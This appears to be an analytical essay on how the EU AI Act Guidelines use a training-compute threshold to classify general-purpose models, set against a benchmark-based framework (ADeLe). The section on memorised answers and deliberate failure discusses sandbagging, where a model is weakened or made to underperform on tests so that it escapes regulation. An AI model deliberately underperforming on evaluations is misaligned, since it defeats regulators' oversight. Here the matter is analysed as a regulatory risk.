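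Cost is the weakest argument for a threshold of 10^23 FLOP. A compute threshold is meant to spare small companies, because only rich ones can afford huge training runs. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, counting only the rental of processors for the final run. Cost rises in proportion to compute, so 10^23 FLOP would cost about $70,000, and the 10^22 of the April draft about $7,000. Staff and failed experiments add a good deal to that, but a start-up or a university department can afford $70,000 of computing. It will also get cheaper, because the amount of computing a dollar buys has been doubling roughly every two years. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP therefore singles out wealthy developers, but one of 10^23 mostly exempts hobbyists and very small projects.

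### A tool designed for another job

Heim and Koessler recommended compute as an initial filter for finding general-purpose models that might cause large-scale harm. Regulators would then look more closely at the models it caught. They also said that some risks, such as copyright and privacy infringements, arise however much compute a model took to train, and that the law should deal with these through duties on all general-purpose models, such as those in Article 53 of the AI Act. But the Commission now uses compute to decide which models Article 53 covers.

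Erben and colleagues recommended using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They proposed raising the systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because the existing one would capture too many. The 10^23 criterion covers far more models. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, when the Guidelines came out, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be.

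Training compute is also better suited to ranking models at the frontier than to deciding whether a model is general. The most advanced models tend to be the ones trained with the most compute, and if all developers become more efficient at once, the order at the top need not change much. Whether a model is general, however, depends on a fixed description in Article 3(63). If developers learn to get the same range of abilities from a tenth of the compute, a threshold that was right in 2025 becomes too high. Erben and colleagues warned about this when they advised against using compute to track a particular level of capability over time.

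The Commission can reply that the JRC study's recommendation did not concern the 10^23 figure, because the study dealt with the systemic-risk threshold in Article 51(2) and the outside experts wrote a separate report on how to categorise models as general-purpose. The study's editors also state that it expresses the views of its authors and not of the Commission. Finally, part of the reason for stopping at 10 or 20 models is that regulators have limited capacity to evaluate each one, whereas Article 53 mostly involves paperwork, so the AI Office can cope with hundreds of models.

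Heim and Koessler also argue that cruder proxies should trigger less burdensome requirements, and that lighter requirements can justify a lower threshold. This helps the Commission, because it makes a rough number more acceptable for triggering paperwork than for triggering safety evaluations. But it does not show that the number separates general models from narrow ones, which was never the purpose of the literature on frontier models.

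### Who supported compute in the consultation

The consultation ran from 22 April to 22 May 2025. Its first question was whether training compute was "currently the best metric for assessing generality and capabilities, despite its various shortcomings". This is a stronger claim than the draft's, which was that compute was the best metric for *legal certainty*. A respondent could therefore answer no and still agree with the AI Office's reason for choosing compute, and some respondents took roughly this position.

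Microsoft came closest to supporting the proposal. In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, it said that capability evaluations were the best metric because they assess generality directly, but that compute could provide legal certainty in the near term. Microsoft's German subsidiary filed the paper in the German parliament's lobbying register. The paper went to the economics ministry on 23 June, according to the Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025).

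Microsoft also compared compute with other quantities, which the Guidelines barely do. It considered the amount of data a worse proxy, because quality matters more than volume, and the amount of money invested worse still. It added that providers would have to track compute anyway to document their energy consumption under the Act. That is true of companies that already know they are providers, but the criterion is for companies still trying to find out, which have no such duty yet. Microsoft wanted an optional capability-based route alongside the number, though it conceded that benchmarks went out of date too quickly and lacked standard methods for the law to rely on them fully.

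The *Consultation Response* (2025) of the Association for Financial Markets in Europe, which represents banks and other financial firms, rejects compute as the best metric for generality but accepts 10^22 FLOP as a reasonable threshold for the time being. AFME's members objected to using compute in isolation and doubted that it would last. They wanted to add the range of tasks a model can do and the number of kinds of input it accepts. They also complained that developers often don't share their compute figures, which banks need to work out their own position when they modify other companies' models.

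FIZ Karlsruhe rejected compute as a criterion outright, but opened with a weak example. It suggested that OpenAI's o4-mini, with a reported 8 billion parameters, might fall below the proposed threshold, and calculated that the model would need at least 400 billion training tokens to reach it. The usual formula gives about 210 billion, and either amount is small for a commercial model of that size.

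Its other objections are better. It noted that token counts are often hard to find, and that developers can use a large model to train a small one (distillation), which makes the small model better than its training compute suggests. It also challenged the claim that benchmarks were immature, because developers already use them to improve and advertise their models, and argued that a company that deliberately scored badly would put off customers. This is a reasonable answer to Heim and Koessler's worry about gaming, at least for companies that compete on published scores. It does not quite answer the AI Office, because a benchmark can show that one model is better than another, which is enough for advertising, without showing how good a model must be to count as general.

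FIZ Karlsruhe proposed that, if the AI Office insisted on compute, it should use two thresholds. Models below a very low threshold would never count as general-purpose, models above a high one always would, and regulators would weigh other factors for models in between. Developers whose models fall outside the two thresholds would have more certainty than under the current Guidelines, but developers whose models fall between them would have less.

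The Business Software Alliance, a trade association for enterprise software companies, argued that the proposal did not provide legal certainty because companies could not plan around a figure that the AI Office already expected to revise. BSA (2025) called the number "an arbitrary threshold" and preferred a qualitative test of whether a model's core capabilities could pose the significant risks the Act covers. But companies would find that test harder to apply in advance than a number, even one that changes every few years. It would also make the classification depend on risk instead of generality, which is the basis of the definition in Article 3(63).

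Four responses are too few to show the balance of opinion, but none of them accepted that compute was the best measure of generality. Three proposed looking at what models can do, either instead of compute or alongside it, and BSA's qualitative test is a similar approach. The Commission kept compute, raised the threshold tenfold and, in its footnote, left open the possibility of using benchmarks.

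## The case for testing generality directly

The most direct way to apply Article 3(63) is to test the model. Moës proposed this in 2022 but did not say what the tests should contain. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) worked out the details for the JRC in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*. Their framework scores a model on four broad abilities and classifies it by the combined result.

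The Joint Research Centre published the framework on 14 October 2025, three months after the Guidelines, but the Commission very probably knew of it earlier. The researchers belonged to a pool of outside experts who worked with the AI Office from September 2024 to June 2025 and gave input on the Guidelines. They thank AI Office staff for comments on their draft. As with the JRC's study of compute thresholds, the views are the authors' own, not the Commission's.

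Burden and colleagues wanted a method that would follow the Act's wording, be easy to apply, be hard to circumvent and last for about two years. Their method follows the wording more closely than a compute threshold can, but it is less clear whether it meets the other three aims.

### Fourteen abilities cut to four

Burden and colleagues count abilities instead of tasks so that they do not have to decide what counts as one task. They reason that a model with several broad abilities can do the many tasks that draw on them. But they acknowledge in a footnote that what counts as a "wide range" still depends on how broadly one defines a task.

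They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human intelligence into broad and narrow abilities and provides the basis for many intelligence tests. In 2021 Tolan and colleagues drew on it for a list of 14 abilities relevant to AI, which range from memory, planning and navigation to emotional self-control and understanding other minds. Burden and colleagues keep four of these:

- *Attention and search* is the ability to focus on relevant information and find items that meet given criteria.
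- *Comprehension and compositional expression* covers understanding ideas and expressing them, in text or in another form.
- *Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction* means generalising from examples and learning from instructions or demonstrations.
- *Quantitative and logical reasoning* means working with numbers and rules to reach new conclusions.

Burden and colleagues dropped the other ten mainly to reduce the work for developers. Some omissions are easy to defend, since a model doesn't need to control a body to be versatile. Leaving out planning is harder to justify now that companies sell models as agents. The researchers regard the four as a minimum, but concede that "a different selection may be defensible".

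A model fails before testing begins if it cannot take instructions for new tasks in any form, such as writing, speech or examples. This requirement alone should exclude the chess and weather models, for which the Commission needed a separate condition about outputs. The remaining models take the tests in whatever form suits them, such as text or speech, and need to be competent in only one.

### From right answers to an ability score

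The tests come from ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), a method that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried out on 15 language models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. All four people who wrote the JRC framework helped develop ADeLe, so their recommendation is not an independent endorsement.

ADeLe is meant to fix a weakness of ordinary benchmarks, which is that a model's score depends on how hard the particular questions are. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 79.8% on questions from an American mathematics competition, but that figure is a poor guide to which questions the model can answer or how it would do on another mathematics test. Burden and colleagues therefore reject simply averaging a model's benchmark scores, and add that some benchmarks are easier than others to pass by guessing.

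ADeLe rates the questions before it rates the model. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scoring guides, each for rating how much a question demands of one ability or field of knowledge, from level 0 (nothing) to level 5 and above. A language model used the guides to give 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks almost 290,000 ratings, and human reviewers checked how well it did this. The same question can rate high on one guide and low on another. For example, in a well-known psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look. This could rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

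The model then answers the questions. To measure its reasoning at level 3, the evaluator uses only the questions that demand level 3 reasoning and no more than level 3 of anything else. Otherwise the model could fail a reasoning question because, for example, it misunderstood a difficult text. The evaluator repeats this at each level to find where the model succeeds half the time. Suppose a model answers 90% of the level 2 questions correctly, 70% at level 3 and 30% at level 4. Its success rate crosses 50% about halfway between levels 3 and 4, so its reasoning score is about 3.5.

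There is some evidence that these ratings measure something real. Zhou and colleagues used them to train a program that predicts whether a model will answer a new question correctly. Burden and colleagues report that its predictions routinely scored 0.85 or higher on AUROC, a common measure of accuracy. At that level, given one question the model gets right and one it gets wrong, the program gives the first a better chance of success at least 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The program also outperformed rival methods on benchmarks it had not seen, which is what a regulator interested in a "wide range" of tasks would want.

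### What a score of 4 means

Article 3(63) requires a model to perform tasks "competently", but a reasoning score of 3.5 does not show whether a model does so. Burden and colleagues want to tie the scale to human performance, so that about one person in 10 can answer a level 1 question, one in 1,000 a level 3 question and one in 10,000 a level 4 question. They propose recruiting people online to answer a few hundred questions for each ability.

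A few dozen answers per question would be enough for easy questions, but confirming that only one person in 100,000 can answer a level 5 question would require testing about 100,000 people. Burden and colleagues suggest testing people on moderately hard questions and extrapolating to the harder ones. They also point out that the results depend on who takes part, since people with scientific training will do better on scientific reasoning than a cross-section of the public.

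If the scale worked as intended, a cut-off of 4 would require a model to solve, half the time, problems that only one person in 10,000 can solve. Very few people would meet that standard, and "competently" does not normally mean anything so strict.

The scale probably does not work as intended yet. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tried to calibrate it to humans using results from school and reasoning tests. They asked language models to estimate how the whole world's population would have done on the same questions. If the levels were right, each step up should divide the number of people who succeed by ten. The factor was about 17 for attention and about 1 for comprehension and expression, where questions at higher levels were hardly any harder for people.

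Attention and comprehension are both among the framework's four abilities. Moving two steps up the attention scale would reduce the share of people who succeed almost 300-fold, while the same increase in comprehension would barely change it. Averaging the two scores is therefore somewhat like averaging measurements in units of different sizes.

These factors are rough because they rest on the language models' estimates. Romero and colleagues checked the method by giving the models one group's results, such as those of younger participants, and asking them to predict the results of everyone who took the test. The predictions were typically off by 3 or 4 percentage points on public reasoning tests, but by 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science. On TIMSS, the groups' unadjusted results correlated better with the overall results (about 0.83) than the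 models' predictions did (0.5 to 0.7). The study is good evidence that the scales need recalibrating, but weaker evidence of what the right values are.

### Fifteen models and two cut-offs

Burden and colleagues offer two ways to decide from the scores whether a model is general-purpose. A regulator can require the average score to reach a cut-off, or require a certain number of abilities, such as three out of four, to reach it. Burden and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of cut-off to the authorities.

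They tried out different rules on the 15 language models that Zhou and colleagues had tested, using scores that nobody had yet calibrated against people. These are the averages for the eight highest-scoring models:

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Cut-off 3.5 | Cut-off 4.0 |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.19 | Pass | Pass |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.40 | Pass | Pass |
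| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 4.40 | 4.34 | Pass | Pass |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | 4.09 | Pass | Pass |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.84 | Pass | Fail |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 3.73 | 3.70 | Pass | Fail |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3.68 | 3.64 | Pass | Fail |
| LLaMA-3.2-90B | 3.63 | 3.58 | Pass | Fail |

The other seven models have arithmetic means between 0.57 and 2.85 and fail at both cut-offs. Raising the cut-off from 3.5 to 4.0 therefore reduces the number of models classified as general-purpose from eight to four.

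Burden and colleagues favour a cut-off of 4.0 because it seems to them to match what users and experts intuitively regard as truly general-purpose, and they give GPT-4o as their example of such a model. But GPT-4o averages 3.90, and it falls below 4.0 whichever mean you use. This may be a slip, but a test of generality that excludes GPT-4o is hard to defend, because GPT-4o was the standard model in ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025. A cut-off of 3.75 would include GPT-4o but exclude LLaMA-3.1-405B, Meta's largest model in the sample, by 0.02 points.

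Even a cut-off of 3.0 may be too strict. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which many people used through ChatGPT in 2023 to write letters, translate and program, scores 2.30. Burden and colleagues say they looked at cut-offs between 3 and 4 to limit how many models would qualify. That may be a sensible policy aim, but it is unrelated to whether a model performs tasks competently.

The ranking is also surprising, because a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters passes at 4.0 while GPT-4o and a LLaMA model with 405 billion fail. The DeepSeek models in the table are small and were trained on the answers of a larger model that had been trained to reason step by step. Zhou and colleagues found that this kind of reasoning improves scores for logic, mathematics, learning and abstraction, whereas knowledge depends mostly on a model's size. The framework gives a lot of weight to those four abilities and has no separate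 score for knowledge, although ADeLe rates it in five fields. If knowledge counted as a fifth ability, the larger models might well outscore the smaller ones. A user who wants help with a tax return, a recipe and a history essay needs a model with both knowledge and reasoning ability.

### Why the cut-off matters more than the formula

Burden and colleagues compared three kinds of average. The arithmetic mean lets a high score compensate for a low one, the geometric mean allows this less, and the harmonic mean penalises low scores most. The choice made almost no difference in practice. For 12 of the 15 models, the arithmetic and harmonic means differ by 0.06 or less. At every quarter-point cut-off from 3.0 to 5.0, the same models pass under all three averages. Eight pass at 3.5, five at 3.75, four at 4.0, three at 4.25 and only o1 at 4.5. Burden and colleagues conclude that a regulator may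 as well use the arithmetic mean, because it is the simplest.

This result depends on the sample, however, because all 15 are language models and most are about equally good at everything the framework measures. A specialised model that scored 5 on three abilities and 1 on the fourth would have an arithmetic mean of 4.0, a geometric mean of about 3.3 and a harmonic mean of 2.5, so whether it counts as general-purpose could depend on the formula. Regulators are most likely to need a test for uneven models like this one, because nobody seriously doubts that o1 is general.

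Two of the four abilities, language and reasoning, have two parts each (comprehension and expression, and logical and quantitative reasoning), and the trial counts each part separately. A model can therefore earn up to six passes, four of them for language and reasoning. Few models qualify if every score must reach the cut-off. Burden and colleagues think this is too harsh, since even the best models have occasional blind spots, and they suggest three out of four as one possibility. They also found that requiring one more pass or one fewer can change whether several models qualify.

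### Memorised answers and deliberate failure

A model may answer a question correctly because the question was in its training data. Evaluators call this contamination, and it is a serious risk for ADeLe, whose questions come from existing benchmarks. One of the 18 scoring guides is used to rate how unusual a question is, which helps identify answers that a model may have memorised. Burden and colleagues also recommend replacing questions regularly and rewording them to see whether the model still succeeds.

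But they want evaluators to publish the datasets and also to restrict access to the test questions. A small company needs to see the test to check its own model, while a regulator needs to keep the questions secret so that nobody can train on them. AI Luminate, a set of safety tests that Vanschoren (2025) describes in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, mixes public and private questions. The same compromise could work here, with public questions for self-assessment and private ones for disputes.

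Deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", is a greater danger than contamination, because contamination raises scores and a provider that wants to avoid regulation would rather lower them. FIZ Karlsruhe replied in the 2025 consultation that low scores would put off customers, but a company could advertise the results of one version and submit a weakened version for testing. The Commission now has the power to counter this by testing the version on sale. Even that version might have hidden abilities. FIZ Karlsruhe itself points out that users remove built-in restrictions from models and share the modified models online as "uncensored" versions.

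A provider could avoid classification under the harmonic mean by severely weakening a single ability, as the model with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1 shows. The arithmetic mean is more resistant to this. Burden and colleagues present the harmonic mean as the cautious option because it makes general-purpose status harder to reach, but a regulator worried about evasion should prefer the arithmetic mean.

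### Tools and prompts

The same model can get different scores depending on its tools and prompt. It makes fewer arithmetic errors with a calculator, can look up facts with web search, and may reason more carefully with a well-written prompt. Burden and colleagues want evaluators to keep the prompt format and settings fixed, give every model the same tools, specified in advance, and allow no human help during the test.

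This makes the scores comparable but leaves the regulator to decide which tools to allow. Chapter V regulates models, not systems, which suggests testing the model alone. But the definition refers to integration into "downstream systems", and a model that can do many tasks only with a search engine will usually have one in practice. Burden and colleagues think the second argument justifies testing models together with other components, but they leave the choice to policymakers. A compute threshold avoids this problem, because adding a calculator to a finished model does not change how much compute was used to train it.

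### What testing would cost

FIZ Karlsruhe considers the effort of running benchmarks negligible compared with that of developing a model, and this is true of the computation. If a model with 2 billion parameters processes 1,000 tokens for each of ADeLe's 16,108 questions, it needs about 6.4 × 10^16 FLOP, roughly a two-millionth of the compute needed to train such a model on 10 trillion tokens. Even if it used a hundred times as many tokens to reason through its answers, the test would take only about a twenty-thousandth of the training compute. Zhou and colleagues also offer a shorter version of the test that gives consistent results.

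The larger costs are in staff and upkeep. A small provider would need someone who can set up the test as prescribed, grade the answers and defend the result. Someone, presumably the AI Office, would have to pay for the human calibration, replace leaked questions and write equivalent tests for other kinds of model. Zhou and colleagues designed ADeLe for language models, so it cannot be applied unchanged to the image and video generators that the Guidelines cover.

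To limit such costs in safety testing, Vanschoren suggests reserving the expensive tests for models that have passed a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. The AI Office could similarly use compute to settle the clear cases of generality and test only the models near the compute threshold. This would resemble the graded approach that FIZ Karlsruhe proposed as a fallback, with benchmarks as one of the factors in the middle band.

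### Are the tests mature enough?

Vanschoren calls capability benchmarks "relatively mature" compared with safety benchmarks, citing MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, and HumanEval, which tests programming. This is compatible with the AI Office's view that benchmarks were too immature for classification, because classifying models is harder than comparing them. Burden and colleagues' own criticism of benchmark averages supports the AI Office's view.

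Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once most models answer nearly every question correctly, which evaluators call saturation. Zhou and colleagues designed their scales so that evaluators can add harder questions and rate them on the same scales. Saturation is a bigger problem for ranking the best models than for testing generality. If the pass mark is 3.5, the test only has to work well for models around 3.5, so it does not matter that o1 has already passed level 5.

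Burden and colleagues recommend revising the cut-off for generality periodically to reflect new models' performance and changing policy aims. If the cut-off rises as models improve, a model could stop counting as general-purpose even though its abilities stay the same. Article 3(63), however, does not define generality by comparison with other models. A fixed cut-off would avoid this problem, but more and more small models would pass it. FIZ Karlsruhe notes that a compute threshold also needs regular revision, so neither approach has much of an advantage here.

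### An optional test, and progress in 2026

The European Commission names no tests and gives no date in the footnote that leaves room for benchmarks. Microsoft wanted an optional capability test and, in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, suggested six categories for comparing advanced models: general reasoning, science and mathematics, spatial understanding, working with long inputs, autonomy and tool use, and software engineering. Only some of these overlap with the four abilities in the JRC framework, which shows that informed people can disagree about what to measure.

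Microsoft also pointed to a precedent in a draft of the code of practice for general-purpose models. The draft would have let providers skip some safety work on a modified model if, among other conditions, it scored no higher than the original on general capability benchmarks. Such a rule is easier to write than a test of generality because the original model's scores set the limit.

If the test were optional, providers would mostly take it when they expected it to exempt their model from the rules. Nearly all of them would then want the model to fail, which is a serious problem if models can be made to underperform deliberately. An optional test would therefore need private questions and supervision, which would make it much less appealing to small companies. A compulsory test would reduce this selection bias, but it would also impose the burden that the Commission wanted to avoid.

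Since the Guidelines came out, the ADeLe method has passed review at *Nature*, which published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. The *ADELE technical blog* defends fixing the abilities in advance instead of extracting them statistically from test results, on the grounds that all cognitive tasks draw on a moderate number of common abilities. If so, a short test could replace a very long list of tasks, but it would not settle which abilities the law requires. Hernández-Orallo, who co-wrote both the ADeLe study and the JRC framework, reports on his website that he has joined the AI Office's scientific panel. The Commission has still not adopted an official test or a pass mark.

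## Whether providers can estimate training compute reliably

A test of generality needs secret questions and an agreed pass mark, whereas a compute threshold needs only an estimate from the provider. The Commission's case for compute therefore depends on how good that estimate is. On the web page that introduces its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission calls the technical criteria in them "straightforward". This is fair for a language model that a company trains from scratch, but much less fair for a small model made from larger ones, as one of the Commission's own examples shows.

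### Counting chips

In an annex to the Guidelines, the European Commission lets providers use any method, as long as they believe the result to be accurate within 30%. It describes two methods. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, and H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips reach. They never reach all of it, because they spend time waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish.

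The annex applies this formula to "Model B", the image generator with a billion parameters mentioned earlier. Its developer reported 200,000 hours of processor time on A100 chips, which is 7.2 × 10^8 seconds. The Commission assumes a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50%:

7.2 × 10^8 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5 = 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission rounds this to 10^23 FLOP, but a model has to exceed 10^23 to meet the criterion. Model B's unrounded figure does so by only 8%, and at a utilisation of 46% it would fall just short. According to Erben and colleagues, language model training typically achieves between 20% and 60% utilisation, which for Model B would give between 4.3 × 10^22 and 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Outsiders have to guess the utilisation, which the developer can measure.

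Halving the precision of the numbers a chip works with typically doubles its peak speed. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a provider has to look up the peak speed for the number format it used. Using the figure for the wrong format can double or halve the estimate.

### Counting parameters and tokens

The second method needs no information about chips. It uses the formula from the first section, C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The annex's "Model D" is a language model with 1.54 billion parameters, trained on 18 trillion tokens:

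6 × 1.54 × 10^9 × 1.8 × 10^13 ≈ 1.66 × 10^23 FLOP

D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, including repeats. Another model in the annex processed the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is 10 trillion.

Of the six operations per parameter, two are used for the prediction and four for the correction. The correction takes twice as many because the training algorithm makes two calculations at each layer as it works backwards through the network. It calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters, to adjust them, and how the error depends on the layer's inputs, to pass the error back to the previous layer.

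The formula assumes that the model uses every parameter once per token and that training adjusts all of them. A "mixture of experts" model instead sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Suppose such a model has 8 billion parameters, uses 1 billion of them for any one token, and trains on 10 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use gives 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold, while counting all of them gives 4.8 × 10^23, which is above it. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the parameters in use. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters but restricts the formula to "some dense" language models, meaning models that use all their parameters. Providers of other models have to work out the number of operations per training step themselves.

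Image models often apply the same parameters to many parts of a picture, so their compute also depends on the picture's size. Parameters that the developer freezes during training need about four operations instead of six. Long texts add work that the formula leaves out, because the model compares each token with those before it, but the omission usually matters little. Erben and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 by a detailed one. They advise using a more detailed formula if most of the training texts are longer than about 100,000 tokens.

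The Commission tries to account for long texts in a footnote, but the condition it sets there is almost meaningless. Under that condition, the formula works if the model has many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens it reads at once. For a text of 120,000 tokens, that means much more than 10,000 parameters, and every commercial language model has many thousands of times as many. The footnote's source, a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues on how language models improve with scale, applies a much stricter condition, using the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token) instead of its number of parameters.

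### One model, two answers

The annex also includes "Model H", a language model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on H100s. The Commission multiplies that time by the chip's peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second and by 50% utilisation to get 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than six times the threshold.

The Commission doesn't name the model, but it is almost certainly Llama 3.2 1B. Meta's *Llama-3.2-1B*, the model's official description, lists the same 370,000 hours on the same chip. It also gives the figures needed for the other formula, which are 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion tokens:

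6 × 1.23 × 10^9 × 9 × 10^12 ≈ 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP

This is about a tenth of the Commission's figure, and it is below the threshold. Trying other values for utilisation does not close the gap:

| Method | Assumption | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Chips | 60% utilisation | 7.9 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Chips | 50% utilisation (the Commission's figure) | 6.6 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Chips | 20% utilisation | 2.6 × 10^23 | Yes |
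| Parameters and tokens | 9 trillion tokens | 6.6 × 10^22 | No |

The two methods would give the same estimate only if the chips had run at 5% of their peak speed. That is possible but remarkably low, so low utilisation probably explains only part of the difference.

Distillation, which trains a model to imitate the outputs of larger "teacher" models, doesn't seem to explain the rest of the gap. Meta says in *Llama 3.2* (2024), its announcement of the model family, that it cut parts away from Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. It then trained what was left to imitate the outputs of the 8B model and of a larger one with 70 billion parameters. Running both teachers on a token takes about 1.6 × 10^11 operations, some 21 times as many as training the small model on it. This work could explain the gap if much of it were included in the 370,000 hours, but Meta lists 86,000 hours for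 generating the teachers' outputs in a separate column. The unexplained hours may have gone on fine-tuning, restarts or other work that the token count leaves out.

For the 10^23 test, the lower figure is probably more accurate. The test counts only operations that contribute directly to updating the model's parameters. The second formula estimates exactly those operations, whereas the estimate from chip hours includes everything the chips were doing. Meta's token count excludes fine-tuning, but fine-tuning would have had to process another 4.5 trillion tokens to raise the total to 10^23. So one of the models the Commission used to justify its threshold may well fall below it.

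In this case the Commission had only a public document to work from. Meta could produce a much better estimate, because it has records of its chips' utilisation and knows how many tokens it used. But the rules, not Meta's records, determine whether the estimate should include the teacher models' compute or the compute used to train the 8B model that Meta cut down to make the small one.

### Which operations count

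The European Commission counts training compute differently for the two thresholds. For the 10^23 threshold, it counts the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For the 10^25 threshold, it counts cumulative compute, which as a general rule includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Commission took this broader definition from recital 111 of the Act, which mentions fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training data produced by another model) as well as the main training run.

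The two counts can differ greatly. Suppose a company uses a 70-billion-parameter model to generate a trillion tokens of text, then trains a 1-billion-parameter model on that text. Generating the text takes about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP (2 × 70 × 10^9 × 10^12), and training the small model takes about 6 × 10^21. The cumulative count includes both, but on a natural reading, the count for the 10^23 threshold includes only the small model's training. The small model is then far below the threshold, even though making it took more than 10^23 FLOP.

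Even the cumulative count leaves out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. If the data is private, the provider must count the operations used to generate all of it, including what it discards, so a provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 counts the operations for all 100. A company could lower its total by publishing its synthetic data, though few would give away valuable data for that reason alone.

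Erben and colleagues would have excluded the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data from the training total. They compared generating this data to assembling any other dataset, and pointed out that the same finished example can take very different amounts of compute, depending on how many others the developer rejected. They acknowledged that recital 111 supports counting this compute, and the Commission followed the recital.

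The cumulative count excludes safety tests, experiments that only gave the developers information, and the training of helper models, such as those that grade answers. It also excludes the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation. Otherwise, a small model's count would include all the compute used to train its larger teacher, and almost any distilled model could cross the threshold.

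The Commission does not say whether a provider must count the compute a teacher model uses to produce outputs for its student. Erben and colleagues would count it if the teacher supplies "soft labels", meaning its probabilities for every possible next token, which is roughly what Meta's teachers did. At 50% utilisation, the 86,000 GPU-hours Meta lists for this work come to about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, shared between Llama 3.2 1B and a 3-billion-parameter model. Adding even half of that to the 1B model's total would raise it from 6.6 × 10^22 to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Whether the 1B model meets the 10^23 FLOP criterion could therefore depend on whether a teacher's output contributes "directly" to a parameter update.

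When a developer merges models or starts from an existing model's parameters, the cumulative count includes the compute used to train the earlier models. Merging two models trained with 6 × 10^22 FLOP each would give a total of at least 1.2 × 10^23. But the Commission states this rule only for cumulative compute and leaves open whether it applies to the 10^23 threshold. If it does, Llama 3.2 1B is well above the threshold, because it was pruned from Llama 3.1 8B. That model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and training a model with 8 billion parameters uses 10^23 FLOP after about 2 trillion.

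The Commission also treats everything a provider develops from a large training run as part of the same model. Since Meta made both Llama models, the small one might not count as a separate model under the Guidelines. But it had a long training run of its own, so one could argue that it does.

### What a 30% margin does near the threshold

The European Commission accepts an estimate if the provider judges it to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure. If a provider reports 9 × 10^22 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere between 6.3 × 10^22 and 1.17 × 10^23, so the model could exceed the threshold of 10^23 FLOP even though the estimate is below it.

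The Commission doesn't say what follows in this case. The natural reading is that the provider compares its best estimate with 10^23 and concludes that the model does not meet the criterion. The provider should still record its method, its assumptions and the uncertainty of the result. The same problem affects every estimate between about 7.7 × 10^22 and 1.43 × 10^23. Model B falls within this range, and Model D is above it.

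A margin of 30% is quite demanding given how much the two methods differ in practice. Erben and colleagues found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 sets of estimates. They also cite an earlier study in which the methods differed by at most a factor of two, even when the researchers had to guess some of the inputs. If two estimates of the same quantity differ by a factor of more than about 1.9, at least one must be outside the Commission's margin. The two estimates for Llama 3.2 1B differ by a factor of almost ten.

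A provider in that position can choose its estimation method, so it has a reason to prefer one that puts its model below the threshold. It must still believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%, but the Commission would find it hard to prove that the provider didn't believe this.

### When a modified model gets a new provider

The 10^23 threshold concerns new models, but companies that modify someone else's model also have to estimate compute. They become providers if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. A fixed number could exclude heavy modifications of small models and include minor changes to very large ones.

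A modifier who trains all the parameters reaches a third of the original compute by using a third as many tokens as the original training. For Model D that is 6 trillion tokens, far more than most companies would use to adapt a model. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 405B took only about 1% as much compute as its main training run. The Commission expects that few modifications currently reach a third of the original compute.

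An error in the estimate of the original model's training compute also changes the threshold for anyone who modifies the model, because that threshold is a third of the original compute. For Llama 3.2 1B, a third of the lower estimate is 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to train the model on 3 trillion more tokens. A third of the higher estimate is enough for about 30 trillion more.

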